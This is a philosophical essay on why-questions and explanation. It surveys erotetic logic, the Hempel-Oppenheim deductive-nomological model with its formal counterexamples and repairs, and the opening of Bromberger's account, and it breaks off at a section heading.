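# Why-questions and the logic of explanation, from Hempel and Oppenheim to erotetic accounts

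## Questions, answers and presuppositions

A why-question has the form "Why is it the case that P?", where P is a statement that the asker takes to be true, such as "the bridge fell" or "the sky is blue". Philosophers call P the topic of the question. Why-questions matter to the philosophy of science because many philosophers hold that to explain something is to answer a why-question. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper opened the modern debate about explanation, wrote that a scientific explanation "may be regarded as an answer to a why-question". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* quotes this remark as the standard statement of the link. Hempel and Oppenheim said little about the question itself. They analysed the answer as a deduction in which a set of sentences containing laws of nature (the explanans) entails the sentence that describes the phenomenon (the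 explanandum).

Later philosophers asked what a why-question takes for granted and what counts as answering it. They looked for tools in erotetic logic, the logic of questions (from the Greek *erotema*, "question"). Erotetic logicians study what questions are, which statements answer them, and which statements give rise to them, a relation that the Polish logician Andrzej Wiśniewski calls evocation. In *Semantics of Questions* (2015), Wiśniewski dates the first attempts at erotetic logic to the 1920s and most of the progress to the 1960s and after, and says the field still has no commonly accepted theory. It does have a good working vocabulary for questions that begin with "whether", "who" or "which". Philosophical accounts of why-questions start from the fact that these questions fit that vocabulary only in part.

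### Sentence, question and act

The word "question" is ordinarily used for a kind of sentence, which logicians call an interrogative, for the act of asking, and for the thing asked, which is the content that the interrogative expresses. Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish these uses in their handbook chapter *Questions* and reserve the word for the content. Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, whose 1976 book gave erotetic logic much of its terminology, likewise described a question as an abstract object for which an interrogative is a piece of notation.

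Questions, interrogative sentences and acts of asking are distinct. "Please, tell me why there is something rather than nothing" asks a question without using an interrogative sentence. In a rhetorical question, a speaker uses an interrogative sentence to assert something rather than to ask. A person can also wonder about a question for years without asking it.

Gottlob Frege came to think that yes-no questions have no content of their own. On his view, "Is Bill coming?" and "Bill is coming" express the same thought, which the speaker uses to make a request in the first case and an assertion in the second. He saw that this account does not cover "Who is coming?", which expresses no complete thought. Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen argue in *Inquisitive Semantics* that it fails for yes-no questions too. If the embedded clauses in "John knows that Bill is coming" and "John knows whether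 Bill is coming" had the same content, the two sentences would mean the same. But if Bill is staying at home and John knows it, the "whether" sentence is true and the "that" sentence is false.

This argument seems decisive. A logic of questions can study the content of an interrogative without first settling what speakers hope to gain by uttering it, just as ordinary logic studies statements without a theory of why people make them. With why-questions, though, content may be harder to separate from the speaker's purpose.

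### Direct answers, corrective answers and presuppositions

Not every reply to a question is an answer. In Wiśniewski's example, someone could reply "It's rather cold outside" to "Who likes Mary?" without answering it. Belnap and Steel therefore picked out a narrower class of replies. A *direct answer* "completely, but just completely, answers the question", meaning that it gives what was requested and nothing more, but it need not be true.

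Their other two terms depend on the notion of a direct answer. A question *presupposes* a statement if and only if the statement must be true for the question to have a true direct answer. A *corrective answer* is a reply that denies a presupposition. Most theorists follow Belnap and Steel in not counting corrective answers as direct, because such replies reject the question instead of answering it.

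The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the whether-question "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" On its most likely reading, the question has exactly three direct answers.

- Jones lives in Italy.
- Jones lives in Spain.
- Jones lives in Germany.

Each of the three direct answers entails that Jones lives in Italy, Spain or Germany. If that disjunction is false, all three answers are false, so the question presupposes the disjunction. "Jones does not live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany" is then a corrective answer. "Jones lives in Italy or Spain" is neither direct nor corrective. It is a *partial answer*, because it narrows the possibilities to two without settling which is true.

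The same sentence can also be read as a yes-or-no question about whether Jones lives in any of the three countries. On that reading it has two direct answers, one of which is "Jones does not live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany." That statement therefore corrects the first question but directly answers the second. Whether a statement counts as an answer depends on the question, and the interrogative sentence alone may not determine which question is meant.

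"Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" is a which-question, a category in which logicians include "who" and "what" questions. It supplies a pattern, "___ was the President of the USA in 1978", rather than a list, and any name in the gap yields a direct answer. "Jimmy Carter was the President of the USA in 1978" is the true direct answer, and "Gerald Ford was the President of the USA in 1978" is a false one. "Someone over three inches tall was the President of the USA in 1978" is true but, on most theories, not an answer. The question presupposes that the USA had exactly one President in 1978, so a reply that it had none, or two, would be corrective.

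A few theorists would classify these replies differently. Pavel Tichý held that the bare name "Jimmy Carter" is the answer and the full sentence is not, while David Braun accepts even the remark about three inches as a correct answer. The encyclopedia rightly concludes that "answer" is a technical term that theorists must define for their own theories. Still, the disagreement is milder than it looks. The question contains a gap and specifies the kind of thing that fills it, so each theorist can say exactly which replies their theory admits.

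Belnap made this precise by splitting an interrogative into a subject and a request. The subject supplies the alternatives. The request specifies how many true alternatives an answer must give and whether it must claim to be complete. For "Who called?" the alternatives all have the form "b called", where b names a person. If the request is for a single example, each alternative is by itself a direct answer. If the request is for the full list, a direct answer must join the alternatives it selects to a clause that closes the list:

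∀x (x is a person who called → x = b₁ ∨ … ∨ x = bₖ)

"Ann called" is thus a direct answer to one question that "Who called?" can express and only a partial answer to another.

### Three ways to model a question

Once a theory specifies what the direct answers are, it can define what a question is. Belnap required any such theory to place the meaning of an interrogative in its answerhood conditions, and Groenendijk and Stokhof adopt this requirement as one of their own constraints. Many philosophers similarly place the meaning of a statement in the conditions under which it is true. Three models implement the idea. To compare them, suppose that only Ann and Bill could have called. There are then four possible worlds: only Ann called, only Bill did, both did, or neither did. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true.

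The logician C. L. Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question is the set of its possible answers. "Who called?" becomes, for example, the two-member set {Ann called, Bill called}. The model is simple, but it lacks a criterion for which propositions belong in the set. Hamblin's grammar for a fragment of English includes "Ann called" but not "only Ann called", with no stated reason for the difference.

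In 1958, Hamblin had suggested a stricter rule, that the possible answers to a question are mutually exclusive and together exhaust the possibilities. The 1973 set meets neither condition, since Ann and Bill may both have called, or neither may have. Groenendijk and Stokhof keep the rule and so get a *partition*, a division of all possible worlds into non-overlapping cells. Two worlds share a cell when the complete true answer is the same in both. "Who called?" puts each of our four worlds in its own cell. "Did Ann call?" makes two cells, one for the worlds where Ann called and one for the rest.

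A complete answer places the actual world in a single cell. A partial answer rules out at least one cell. For example, "Ann called", as a reply to "Who called?", rules out two of the four. The model also yields a logic of questions, in which one question entails another when every cell of the first lies inside some cell of the second. "Who called?" entails "Did Ann call?" because any complete answer to the first also answers the second.

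On Groenendijk and Stokhof's account, every question has exactly one complete true answer in each world, but some questions plainly have several. They raise the problem themselves with "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" If the station and the bookshop both sell them, either "at the station" or "at the bookshop" is a perfectly good answer, because the asker only wants to know one place that sells them.

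*Inquisitive semantics*, which Ciardelli, Groenendijk, Roelofsen and others have developed since the late 2000s, handles such cases by identifying a question with the set of all pieces of information that *resolve* it. A piece of information is again the set of worlds it leaves open. Suppose the asker knows that at least one of the two shops sells the paper. Three worlds remain: only the station sells it (s), only the bookshop does (b), or both do (sb). The information {s, sb} resolves the question because it guarantees a paper at the station, and {b, sb} resolves it because it guarantees one at the bookshop. The information {s, b} does not resolve it, because the asker would know that exactly one shop has the paper but not which. Any subset of a resolving set also resolves the question, since adding information cannot make a resolved question open again. Logicians call a collection with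 this property downward closed.

The two largest resolving sets, {s, sb} and {b, sb}, overlap in the world where both shops sell the paper, whereas the cells of a partition cannot overlap. Any partition can be turned into an inquisitive question by taking its cells together with all their subsets, so the inquisitive model is strictly more general. It also gives the criterion that Hamblin's model lacked. In simple cases like this one, it recovers something close to Belnap and Steel's "just completely", because the largest resolving sets carry just enough information to settle the question.

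The approach has grown into a logic in its own right. In *Inquisitive Logic*, Ciardelli (2022) treats answerhood as a form of entailment, so that a statement answers a question in much the same sense as premises entail a conclusion. *Inquisitive first-order logic is neither compact nor recursively axiomatizable* (2026) shows that once the logic includes names and quantifiers, no checkable list of axioms and rules can capture all its valid inferences.

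### Why "why" is different

Some of the vocabulary for describing questions like "Who called?" also applies to why-questions. "Why did she call?" has a true answer only if she did call, so it presupposes its topic, that she called, and "She didn't call" is a corrective answer.

Direct answers are harder to define for why-questions than for which-questions. In the which-question pattern "___ called", the gap takes a name, and once a name is filled in, everyone knows what would make the sentence true. In the corresponding why-question pattern, "She called because ___", the gap takes any sentence, and the pattern doesn't explain what "because" requires. "She called because her mother was ill" looks like an answer, but the pattern doesn't settle whether "She called because the Nile floods in summer" is a false answer or no answer at all. Checking the parts doesn't help either, since it may be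 true that she called and that her mother was ill, even if she called about something else.

The three models also face this difficulty. Each requires a prior account of what counts as an answer, a complete answer, or information that resolves the question. To draw a partition for "Why did she call?", we would have to say when two worlds in which she called agree about why she called, which is what we wanted to learn from the theory.

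Hamblin's principle that to know a question is to know what counts as an answer to it is therefore open to doubt. The encyclopedia article *Questions*, which surveys Hamblin's postulates and their critics, mentions two sorts of counterexample. One is Jonathan Ginzburg's "What is the word for 'relaxation' in Chukotian?", which people understand even though they could not produce a single candidate answer. This is only a weak objection, because they still know that the answer will be a word of Chukotian and lack only the vocabulary. The other comes from Sylvain Bromberger, who gave the first influential theory of why-questions in 1966 and argued that pursuing why-questions to which nobody can yet formulate any answer is essential to science. Hempel and Oppenheim's own example, "Why do the planets move in elliptical orbits with the sun at one focus?", supports him. Johannes Kepler could ask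 that in 1609, but he could not have listed universal gravitation among the possible answers, and nothing in the words of the question would have led him to it.

Bromberger also drew the contrast in a way that does not depend on what anyone knows. Any true factual statement can be turned into a question that it correctly answers. For example, replacing "forty feet" with "what" in "The pole is forty feet high" and tidying the grammar gives "What is the height of the pole?" The procedure is mechanical, so someone who knew nothing about poles could carry it out.

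No such procedure yields a why-question. To find a why-question that "The pole is forty feet high" answers, one must find something that the pole's height explains. The length of its shadow is a candidate, but seeing this takes some knowledge of light, which the statement about the pole does not provide. Some facts may explain nothing, so stating them would answer no why-question.

Bromberger's contrast holds in the form that matters. We can use grammar and logic to get from a fact to the what-questions it answers, but not to the things it explains. A logician might object that any truth can be made to answer a why-question by joining it with "or" to a false statement. For example, "Because the pole is forty feet high" would answer "Why is it the case that either the pole is forty feet high or the moon is made of cheese?" But this method assumes that an either-or statement can hold *because*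 one of its halves does, which is a substantive view about what "because" means. It also never produces a question that anyone investigating poles would ask.

This is not due to an oddity in English syntax. Bromberger thought that why-interrogatives are built differently from other interrogatives, but *Bromberger on the Syntax of Why-Interrogatives* argues that the case for this fails, and that "why" leaves a gap in its sentence much as "who" does in "Who did she call?" If that is correct, why-interrogatives are built like the others and differ only in what it takes to fill the gap.

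The main accounts disagree about what determines which propositions can answer a why-question. Bromberger tries to define the correct answer as far as possible by its formal relation to laws and to the topic. Bas van Fraassen holds that context, including the interests and background knowledge of the people asking, determines what sort of thing would count as a reason. Bradford Skow holds that answers to ordinary why-questions cite causes or grounds (the facts in virtue of which another fact holds). Work outside this tradition sometimes takes a side without argument. For example, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), which presents a formal model of how speakers choose explanations for their listeners, assumes that why-questions request causal information and builds this into the meaning of "because".

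If context determines what counts as an answer, then in the telephone example "because her mother was ill" may answer the question when a friend asks it but not when a telephone engineer does. If the world determines it, the mother's illness either was a reason why she called or was not, and the engineer's lack of interest affects only which true answer is worth giving.

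## Hempel and Oppenheim: explanation as deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, take "Why does the phenomenon happen?" to mean "according to what general laws, and by virtue of what antecedent conditions" it happens. Their analysis leaves out the interests of the person asking. For example, when an oar looks bent to someone in a rowing boat, the laws are mainly the law of refraction and the law that water is optically denser than air. The antecedent conditions are that the oar is practically straight and that part of it is under water.

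Under this paraphrase, only a set of statements that includes laws and entails the topic can fill the gap in "She called because ___".

### The thermometer and the four conditions

Suppose someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water. The mercury column drops slightly and then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the surface of the mercury falls. A moment later the heat reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass, so the column climbs.

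Some sentences in this account state antecedent conditions, for example that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is now in hot water. Others state laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. In full, they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. The general form is

C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ ⊢ E

where the C's are antecedent conditions, the L's are laws, and ⊢ means "entail". The C's and L's together are the explanans, and E is the explanandum. Hempel later called an explanation of this form deductive-nomological, or D-N, from the Greek *nomos*, "law".

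Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation.

- **R1.** The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- **R2.** The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
- **R3.** The explanans has empirical content, so experiment or observation could in principle test it.
- **R4.** The sentences of the explanans are true.

R3 follows from R1, because an explanans that entails a description of an observable event has at least one testable consequence. Hempel and Oppenheim list it separately because some well-known explanations violate it. Their main target is the vitalist biologists, who appealed to an "entelechy" or vital force. The trouble is that vitalists had no laws of entelechies, so their explanations fail R2 as well. Gravitational fields are as invisible as entelechies, but physicists can use them in explanations because they have laws for the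 strength of the fields and the motion of bodies in them.

Few everyday answers to why-questions meet R1 or R2. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" includes no law, and nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. Hempel and Oppenheim call such answers incomplete. Some are easy to complete, such as the claim that a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it in hot tea. We usually could not complete a critic's claim that the peculiarities of an artist's work come from a neurosis. "She called because her mother was ill" also seems hard to complete, since no known law leads from a parent's illness to a telephone call. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel compared a causal claim with unspecified laws and conditions to a note that treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as the location gets narrower.

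That position is coherent, but people who know no relevant laws give and accept answers like the one about the telephone call all the time, and they seem to be right. Bradford Skow goes further and argues that laws are not among the reasons why an event happened.

### Truth and prediction

R4 requires the explanans to be true, which may seem too strict because scientists can never be certain that their laws are true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the explanans. Under that weaker condition, an explanation with excellent support would be correct at first and then stop being correct if later findings counted heavily against it. Hempel and Oppenheim think we would rather say that it never was correct, although people once had good reason to believe it was. This seems right, and it matches how we treat other questions. "Gerald Ford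 was the President of the USA in 1978" would not have been the true answer even if all the newspapers had printed it.

The conditions cause trouble for one of Hempel and Oppenheim's own examples. They say we can explain Galileo's law of free fall by deducing it from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. But Newton's theory implies that a falling body's acceleration increases slightly as it nears the ground, whereas Galileo's law makes it constant. If Newton's laws are true, Galileo's is strictly false, and no valid deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Hempel acknowledged this in 1965 and called such cases approximative explanations.

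Hempel and Oppenheim also hold that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in what we know and when. If we know that E has happened and then find the laws and conditions from which it follows, we have explained it. If we start with the laws and conditions and derive E before it happens, we have predicted it. They conclude that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction, had someone considered the laws and conditions in time.

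Hempel and Oppenheim say that an explanation's predictive force makes it important, because it lets us anticipate and control events. Dewulf (2022) argues in *Beyond Hempel* that Hempel never motivated the assumption that explanation is an aim of science. The remark about predictive force comes close to a motivation, but it only shows why we should want predictions, and someone who could predict every event might still ask why it happens.

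### What counts as a law

R2 depends on a distinction between laws and generalisations that merely happen to be true. Suppose that every apple in a certain basket at a certain time is red. We would not explain the colour of one of these apples by saying that it came from the basket. Hempel and Oppenheim think this is because the generalisation refers to a particular object, the basket. But Kepler's and Galileo's laws also refer to particular objects, so Hempel and Oppenheim distinguish *fundamental* laws, which cannot refer to particular objects, from *derivative* laws, which can if they follow from fundamental ones.

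An invented word can get around the ban on naming particular objects. If "ferple" means "either an apple in that basket at that time or a sample of ferric oxide", then "Everything ferple is red" is true and universal and names no object. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore allow only "purely qualitative" predicates in fundamental laws, such as "soft" or "warmer than", which we can define without mentioning any particular thing. They admit that they cannot define this class of predicates exactly.

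Even with an exact definition, the account would let in too much. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, compares two generalisations:

- No gold sphere has a mass greater than 100,000 kg.
- No enriched uranium sphere has a mass greater than 100,000 kg.

Suppose both statements are true. The uranium statement is true as a matter of law, because a few kilograms of enriched uranium are enough to start a chain reaction. The gold statement is true only by accident, because nothing prevents anyone from making such a sphere. Yet both are universal and use only qualitative predicates once we express the mass in atomic units. Salmon concludes, surely rightly, that Hempel and Oppenheim failed to distinguish laws from accidental generalizations.

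### The formal definition

The third part of the 1948 paper replaces the informal conditions with a definition for a simple artificial language. The language has names (a, b), predicates (P, Q), the usual connectives and quantifiers, and no numbers, so it cannot express the thermometer explanation. A *singular* sentence has no variables. A *basic* sentence is a singular sentence without connectives, such as Pa, or the negation of one, such as ¬Pa. A *theory* is a true sentence that begins with quantifiers and either contains no names or follows from true sentences that begin with quantifiers and contain no names. Every law is a theory, but a theory may also contain "there is", as in "for every atom there is a nucleus".

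The definition covers only explanations of particular facts. Hempel and Oppenheim could not extend it to laws because they saw no general way to distinguish deductions that explain a law from those that don't. For example, Kepler's laws follow from Newton's, but they also follow from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, and nobody would call the second deduction an explanation.

For a singular explanandum E, the explanans is a pair (T, C), where T combines the general premises and C the particular ones. Definition 7.5 states two necessary conditions for (T, C) to be a *potential explanans* for E:

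1. T is generalised, and not equivalent to any singular sentence, and C is singular.
2. E follows from T and C together, but not from C alone.

A potential explanans is an *explanans* under definition 7.6 if T is a theory and C is true. The requirement that the explanandum not follow from C alone rules out explaining why Mary is blonde by citing the law of gravitation and the fact that she is blonde and blue-eyed.

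Hempel and Oppenheim show that banning any overlap in content between C and E would rule out nearly every explanation. In the simplest good explanation, a is Q because a is P and every P is Q. The explanandum Qa is equivalent to (Pa ∨ Qa) ∧ (¬Pa ∨ Qa). The first conjunct follows from Pa alone, and the second follows from the law alone. Their theorem 7.7 is that every explanation of a singular sentence splits in this way. They therefore allow partial self-explanation and try to rule out only complete self-explanation.

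Conditions (1) and (2) are not enough for that. Let E be "Mount Everest is snowcapped" and let T be "All metals are good conductors of heat". One instance of T is "If the Eiffel Tower is metal, it is a good conductor of heat". Let C be the conditional whose "if" part is this instance and whose "then" part is E. C is true because E is true, and a conditional in this logic is true whenever its "then" part is. T entails the instance, which together with C entails E, but C alone does not entail E. So if 7.5 were the full definition, the conductivity of metals would explain the snow on Everest, and any law would explain any particular fact.

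The fault lies in C. It is equivalent to "Either the Eiffel Tower is metal and not a good conductor, or Everest is snowcapped". Anyone who accepts T must reject the part about the tower, and can therefore establish C only by establishing that Everest is snowcapped. Definition 7.8 accordingly keeps the requirements that T be generalised, that C be singular and that the two together entail E, and it adds a third:

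3. T is compatible with at least one class of basic sentences that entails C but does not entail E.

In other words, there must be a way to verify C that neither verifies E nor refutes T. The Everest argument fails this test because the only way to verify its C without mentioning Everest is to find that the tower is metal and not a good conductor, which T rules out. The new condition also makes it unnecessary to require separately that E not follow from C alone, because if C entailed E, every class of sentences that entailed C would also entail E.

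### The 1961 counterexample

In 1961 Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague proved that 7.8 is still too weak, because under it almost any theory can explain almost any singular sentence. Salmon illustrates the proof with the theory that everyone is imperfect (∀xFx) and the fact that Hempel is male (Ha). Let G mean "is a philosopher" and b be the philosopher W. V. Quine.

1. ∀xFx. This is the theory, which we assume to be true.
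2. ∀x∀y(Fx ∨ (Gy → Hy)). This follows from line 1, because if everything is F, then "Fx or anything you like" holds for every x. Call it T′.
3. (Fb ∨ ¬Ga) → Ha. This is the particular premise C, which is true because Ha is true.
4. Fb ∨ (Ga → Ha). This is the instance of line 2 for b and a.
5. Fb → Ha. This follows from line 3, because Fb is enough to make its "if" part true.
6. ¬Ga → Ha. This follows from line 3 for the same reason.
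7. If the left half of line 4 holds, we have Fb, and line 5 gives Ha.
8. If the right half holds, we have Ga → Ha. Either Ga is true, which gives Ha at once, or ¬Ga is true, which gives Ha by line 6.
9. Ha. One half of line 4 must hold, and both lead here.

The explanans is the pair (T′, C). Line 1 only guarantees that T′ is true. To check condition (3), take the class {¬Fb, Ga}. It entails C, because it makes the "if" part of C false, but it does not entail Ha. It is compatible with T′, since Quine could be perfect and every philosopher male. All the conditions hold, so under the definition, (T′, C) explains why Hempel is male.

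The weakening from line 1 to line 2 is essential because the class {¬Fb, Ga} contradicts ∀xFx, so the original theory would have failed condition (3). The definition thus has the odd result that T′ explains a fact that a stronger theory that entails T′ does not. In *Explanation Revisited*, Kaplan (1961) makes it a criterion of adequacy that if a theory explains a fact, any theory that entails the first theory also explains that fact. If we add this criterion without changing the definition, universal imperfection itself explains why Hempel is male.

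Kaplan also identifies the mistake in condition (3), which requires only a *possible* way of verifying C, so the basic sentences involved need not be true. In the example, ¬Fb is false, since everything is F. The only other way to verify C with basic sentences is to verify Ha. So C has the same defect as the premise about Everest, but condition (3) allows C by counting the verification from ¬Fb, which could not actually take place.

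In Kaplan's revised definition, C must be a conjunction of true basic sentences. A theory *directly* explains a disjunction of basic sentences if the disjunction follows from the theory and such a C but not from C alone. It explains any other singular sentence that follows from the ones it directly explains. In 1963 Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair, requiring that E not entail any conjunct of C when C is written in conjunctive normal form (a conjunction of disjunctions). In our example C becomes (¬Fb ∨ Ha) ∧ (Ga ∨ Ha). Ha entails both conjuncts, so Kim's rule excludes the argument.

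Salmon regards the 1961 result as a technical defect that can be fixed by technical means, and points out that both counterexamples rely on the rule that lets us infer "p or q" from p, whatever q may be. His assessment is fair for these two cases. The repairs keep irrelevant laws out of an explanation, but they don't rule out relevant laws used in the wrong direction.

### How much a theory explains

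Theories differ in how much initial information they need and how many data they let us derive from it. In the last part of their 1948 paper, Hempel and Oppenheim try to measure this as the *systematic power* of a theory T with respect to a finite set of data K. The technical content of that part is Hempel's.

The obvious measure is the share of sentences in K that we can derive from the others using T. Let T be "Every P is Q". The three lists below contain the same information.

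| Data | Derivable from the rest | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pa, Qa, ¬Pb, ¬Qb, Qc, ¬Pd | Qa and ¬Pb | 2/6 = 1/3 |
| Pa ∧ Qa, ¬Pb ∧ ¬Qb, Qc, ¬Pd | none | 0 |
| Pa ∧ ¬Qb, Qa ∧ ¬Pb, Qc, ¬Pd | Qa ∧ ¬Pb | 1/4 |

A theory should not lose explanatory power when two sentences of the data are joined with "and", so Hempel and Oppenheim break the data down into the smallest possible pieces before counting. A *minimal sentence* is a disjunction that contains, for every atomic sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. If the language has one name, a, and two predicates, P and Q, there are four minimal sentences. The data {Pa, Qa} are equivalent to three of them: Pa ∨ Qa, Pa ∨ ¬Qa and ¬Pa ∨ Qa. With the help of T we can derive ¬Pa ∨ Qa from the other two, but we cannot derive any two of the three from the remaining one, so the systematic power of T for these data is 1/3.

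In this example ¬Pa ∨ Qa follows from T alone, without the data. Hempel and Oppenheim prove that this always happens. Minimal sentences share no content, so any minimal sentence that T lets us derive from others must follow from T alone. Systematic power is therefore the proportion of the data's minimal sentences that T entails by itself. In a language with just the four names and two predicates of the table, all three lists get the same value, 25/36.

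The measure still depends on the language. If we add an unused name b to the one-name example, the power of "Every P is Q" with respect to {Pa, Qa} rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the theory and the data are unchanged. Hempel and Oppenheim generalise the measure by allowing minimal sentences to have different weights, and they leave the choice of weights open. They use the neutral word "systematic" because it covers both explanation and prediction, which the measure treats alike. We cannot use the measure to judge which of two deductions better answers a why-question.

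### The pole and the wire

A 40-foot pole stands upright on level ground. A taut wire 50 feet long runs from its top to a point on the ground 30 feet from its foot. Why is the pole 40 feet high? By Pythagoras's theorem, whenever a taut 50-foot wire joins the top of an upright pole to a point on level ground 30 feet from its foot, the pole is 40 feet high, since 30² + 40² = 50². This generalisation and the facts about the wire entail the pole's height. The premises are true and testable, and the deduction needs the generalisation, so the argument meets R1 to R4.

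But the wire does not explain the height of the pole, which would be 40 feet high even if nobody had attached a wire to it. The reverse deduction is much more promising as an explanation. If someone asks why the wire is 50 feet long, we can reply that it had to reach from the top of a 40-foot pole to a peg 30 feet away. Both deductions are valid and use the same geometry, so their logical form cannot be what makes only one of them explanatory. The example is Sylvain Bromberger's, and his theory of why-questions contains a condition meant to exclude it. Van Fraassen's story of a tower and its shadow starts from the same difficulty.

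A defender of the model might say that a theorem of geometry is not a law of nature. That would not help for long, because Hempel himself describes a case with an undoubted physical law. The period t of a simple pendulum depends on its length l and the acceleration of free fall g:

t = 2π√(l/g)

From a pendulum's length of 100 centimetres we can deduce its period of two seconds, and from the period we can deduce the length. Hempel grants that people readily accept that the length explains the period, but not that the period explains the length. He suggests that this is because we can change the length at will and thereby control the period. But he objects that we can also change the period at will, by changing the length. He concludes that common sense gives no clear grounds for calling only one of these deductions an explanation.

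This reply is weak because we change the period by changing the length, not the other way round. Also, if we carry the pendulum up a mountain, where g is smaller, the period changes but the length does not. Hempel sets such cases aside by assuming that the pendulum stays where it is, but they show which quantity depends on the other.

According to Fermat's principle, light travelling between two points takes the path that needs the least time. So if we know that a beam travelled from A to B, and what media it crossed, we can deduce that it passed through a point C on the way. Hempel sees no good reason to deny that this deduction explains why the beam passed through C, even though the beam reaches B only afterwards. He thinks we are uneasy because we expect an explanation to cite what *brought about* the event, and he doubts that anyone can make that idea precise.

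Many philosophers have concluded that a correct answer to a why-question must cite causes. In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim described their model as an account of causal explanation. However, as Salmon points out, their formal definition contains no causal requirement, and by 1965 Hempel denied that causation is essential to explanation.

### Reasons why and reasons to believe

In 1965 Hempel distinguished two kinds of why-question. An *explanation-seeking* question, such as "Why do the planets move in ellipses?", normally presupposes that its topic is true and asks what explains it. A *reason-seeking* or *epistemic* question asks for evidence. If a forecaster says that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, the reply "Why should this be so?" is a request for grounds to believe the forecast and does not presuppose that it is true. Hempel thinks a clearer wording would be "What reasons are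 there for believing that P?"

Hempel holds that any adequate answer to "Why is it the case that P?" must also be a potential answer to "What grounds are there for believing P?" This keeps the half of the 1948 thesis on which every explanation could have served as a prediction. It does not imply that every good reason to believe P explains why P is true.

In the pole example, the wire and the distance are excellent reasons to *believe* that the pole is 40 feet high, and a surveyor might well rely on them. They answer the reason-seeking question but not the explanation-seeking one. Hempel's distinction between these questions therefore describes the counterexample correctly, but his model provides no way to apply it. We should expect a conclusive answer to a reason-seeking question to be a valid deduction from true premises, and R1 to R4 add only that the premises must be testable and include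 a law.

### What Hempel leaves to pragmatics

In Hempel's view, the asker's circumstances matter partly because they settle which question is at issue. He argues that nobody can explain "the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79" as a whole, because the event has infinitely many aspects, down to the path of the lava and the fate of each victim. We can explain only *that* it lasted so many hours or *that* it killed more than a thousand people in Pompeii. The context of an inquiry determines which of these sentences we want explained.

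Even after we fix the sentence to be explained, there may be more than one correct explanation. Suppose someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time, and it gets longer. We can deduce that it lengthened from the law that copper rods lengthen when heated, or from the law that they lengthen under stress. Hempel counts each deduction as a complete explanation of why the rod lengthened. A why-question on this model can therefore have several complete true answers, like the question of where to buy an Italian newspaper. Neither deduction explains why the rod lengthened by a certain amount, however. For that we need quantitative laws for the joint effect of heat and stress.

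Hempel leaves the asker's knowledge and interests out of the model, except in the choice of question. He recalls a newspaper story about a man who was puzzled that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood directly under the thermostat, warmed it and so shut off the heating. Learning this was presumably enough to satisfy him, but it might have meant nothing to someone who had never heard of thermostats. Explanation in this sense is always *for* somebody, and Hempel calls this notion pragmatic.

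Hempel compares explanation with proof. An argument may convince a beginner and fail to satisfy a mathematician, or the reverse. But logicians can define proof in a given system without mentioning any person, and Hempel wants an equally objective concept of explanation. He therefore dismisses the complaint that scientists rarely write out their explanations in D-N form, since mathematicians rarely write out formal proofs either. Michael Scriven objected that we can explain to a Yugoslav garage mechanic what is wrong with a car without using language at all. Hempel answered that this is like criticising a definition of mathematical proof because it does not fit "86 proof Scotch".

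Hempel also accepts that a D-N explanation may fail to remove someone's puzzlement. People often ask why P is the case because they expected otherwise. If a teaspoon melts in a cup of hot punch, we want to know how that could possibly happen, and we need to hear that some alloys melt at low temperatures. A deduction of P from laws may not help until someone corrects the mistaken assumption behind our expectation.

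The comparison with proof is a good answer to Scriven's mechanic example and to complaints about style, but it works less well against the pole example. An argument can meet the model's conditions for explaining the pole's height and still not satisfy any ordinary asker as an explanation, however much they knew about poles and wires. Hempel could attribute this to pragmatics only by holding that the direction of explanation itself depends on who is asking. Van Fraassen later defended that view, but it would make explanation much less like proof than Hempel wanted.

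## Bromberger: the correct answer to a why-question

Suppose someone heats a sample of gas at constant pressure and it expands. A D-N explanation of the expansion needs three premises: a law about when gases expand, the fact that the sample is a gas, and the fact that its temperature rose while its pressure stayed constant. But if someone asks why the gas expanded, we normally mention only the temperature and the pressure. Hempel would call that reply incomplete. Sylvain Bromberger, in his 1966 paper "Why-Questions", counts it as the correct answer and tries to define what distinguishes that premise from the other two.

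Bromberger keeps the D-N model as a necessary condition, so every correct answer must be a premise of some D-N explanation. He adds conditions meant to pick out the right premise and exclude bad explanations, such as deriving the height of the pole from the wire. Shaheen (2014), in *Meaning and Explanation*, objects that such a theory cannot teach us anything new about explanation, because it uses an existing account of explanation to specify the answers. That is fair about laws and deduction. But Bromberger's extra conditions compare what happened with what a simpler, false generalisation would lead us to expect, and Hempel's model contains no such comparison.

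### Which questions the theory covers

Bromberger discusses why-questions in *normal form*. These begin with "why", continue with the word order of a yes-or-no question, and contain no parenthetical verbs such as "think" or "suppose". If we delete "why" from "Why did this gas expand?", we get its *inner question*, "Did this gas expand?" The affirmative answer to the inner question, "This gas expanded", is both the presupposition and the topic of the why-question.

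The ban on parenthetical verbs keeps this procedure from finding the wrong topic. Someone who asks "Why do you think the gas expanded?" may want to know why the gas expanded, but deleting "why" leaves "Do you think the gas expanded?", which is a question about your opinion. The procedure also ignores which word the speaker stresses, a choice Bromberger later defended against van Fraassen.

As Shaheen notes, Bromberger sets aside questions about human acts, intentions and mental states, along with questions we answer by giving evidence. "Why did she call?" is therefore outside his theory. Bromberger thus avoids the trouble Hempel had with the telephone call, but his theory doesn't cover a large share of the why-questions people ask every day.

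### General rules and abnormic laws

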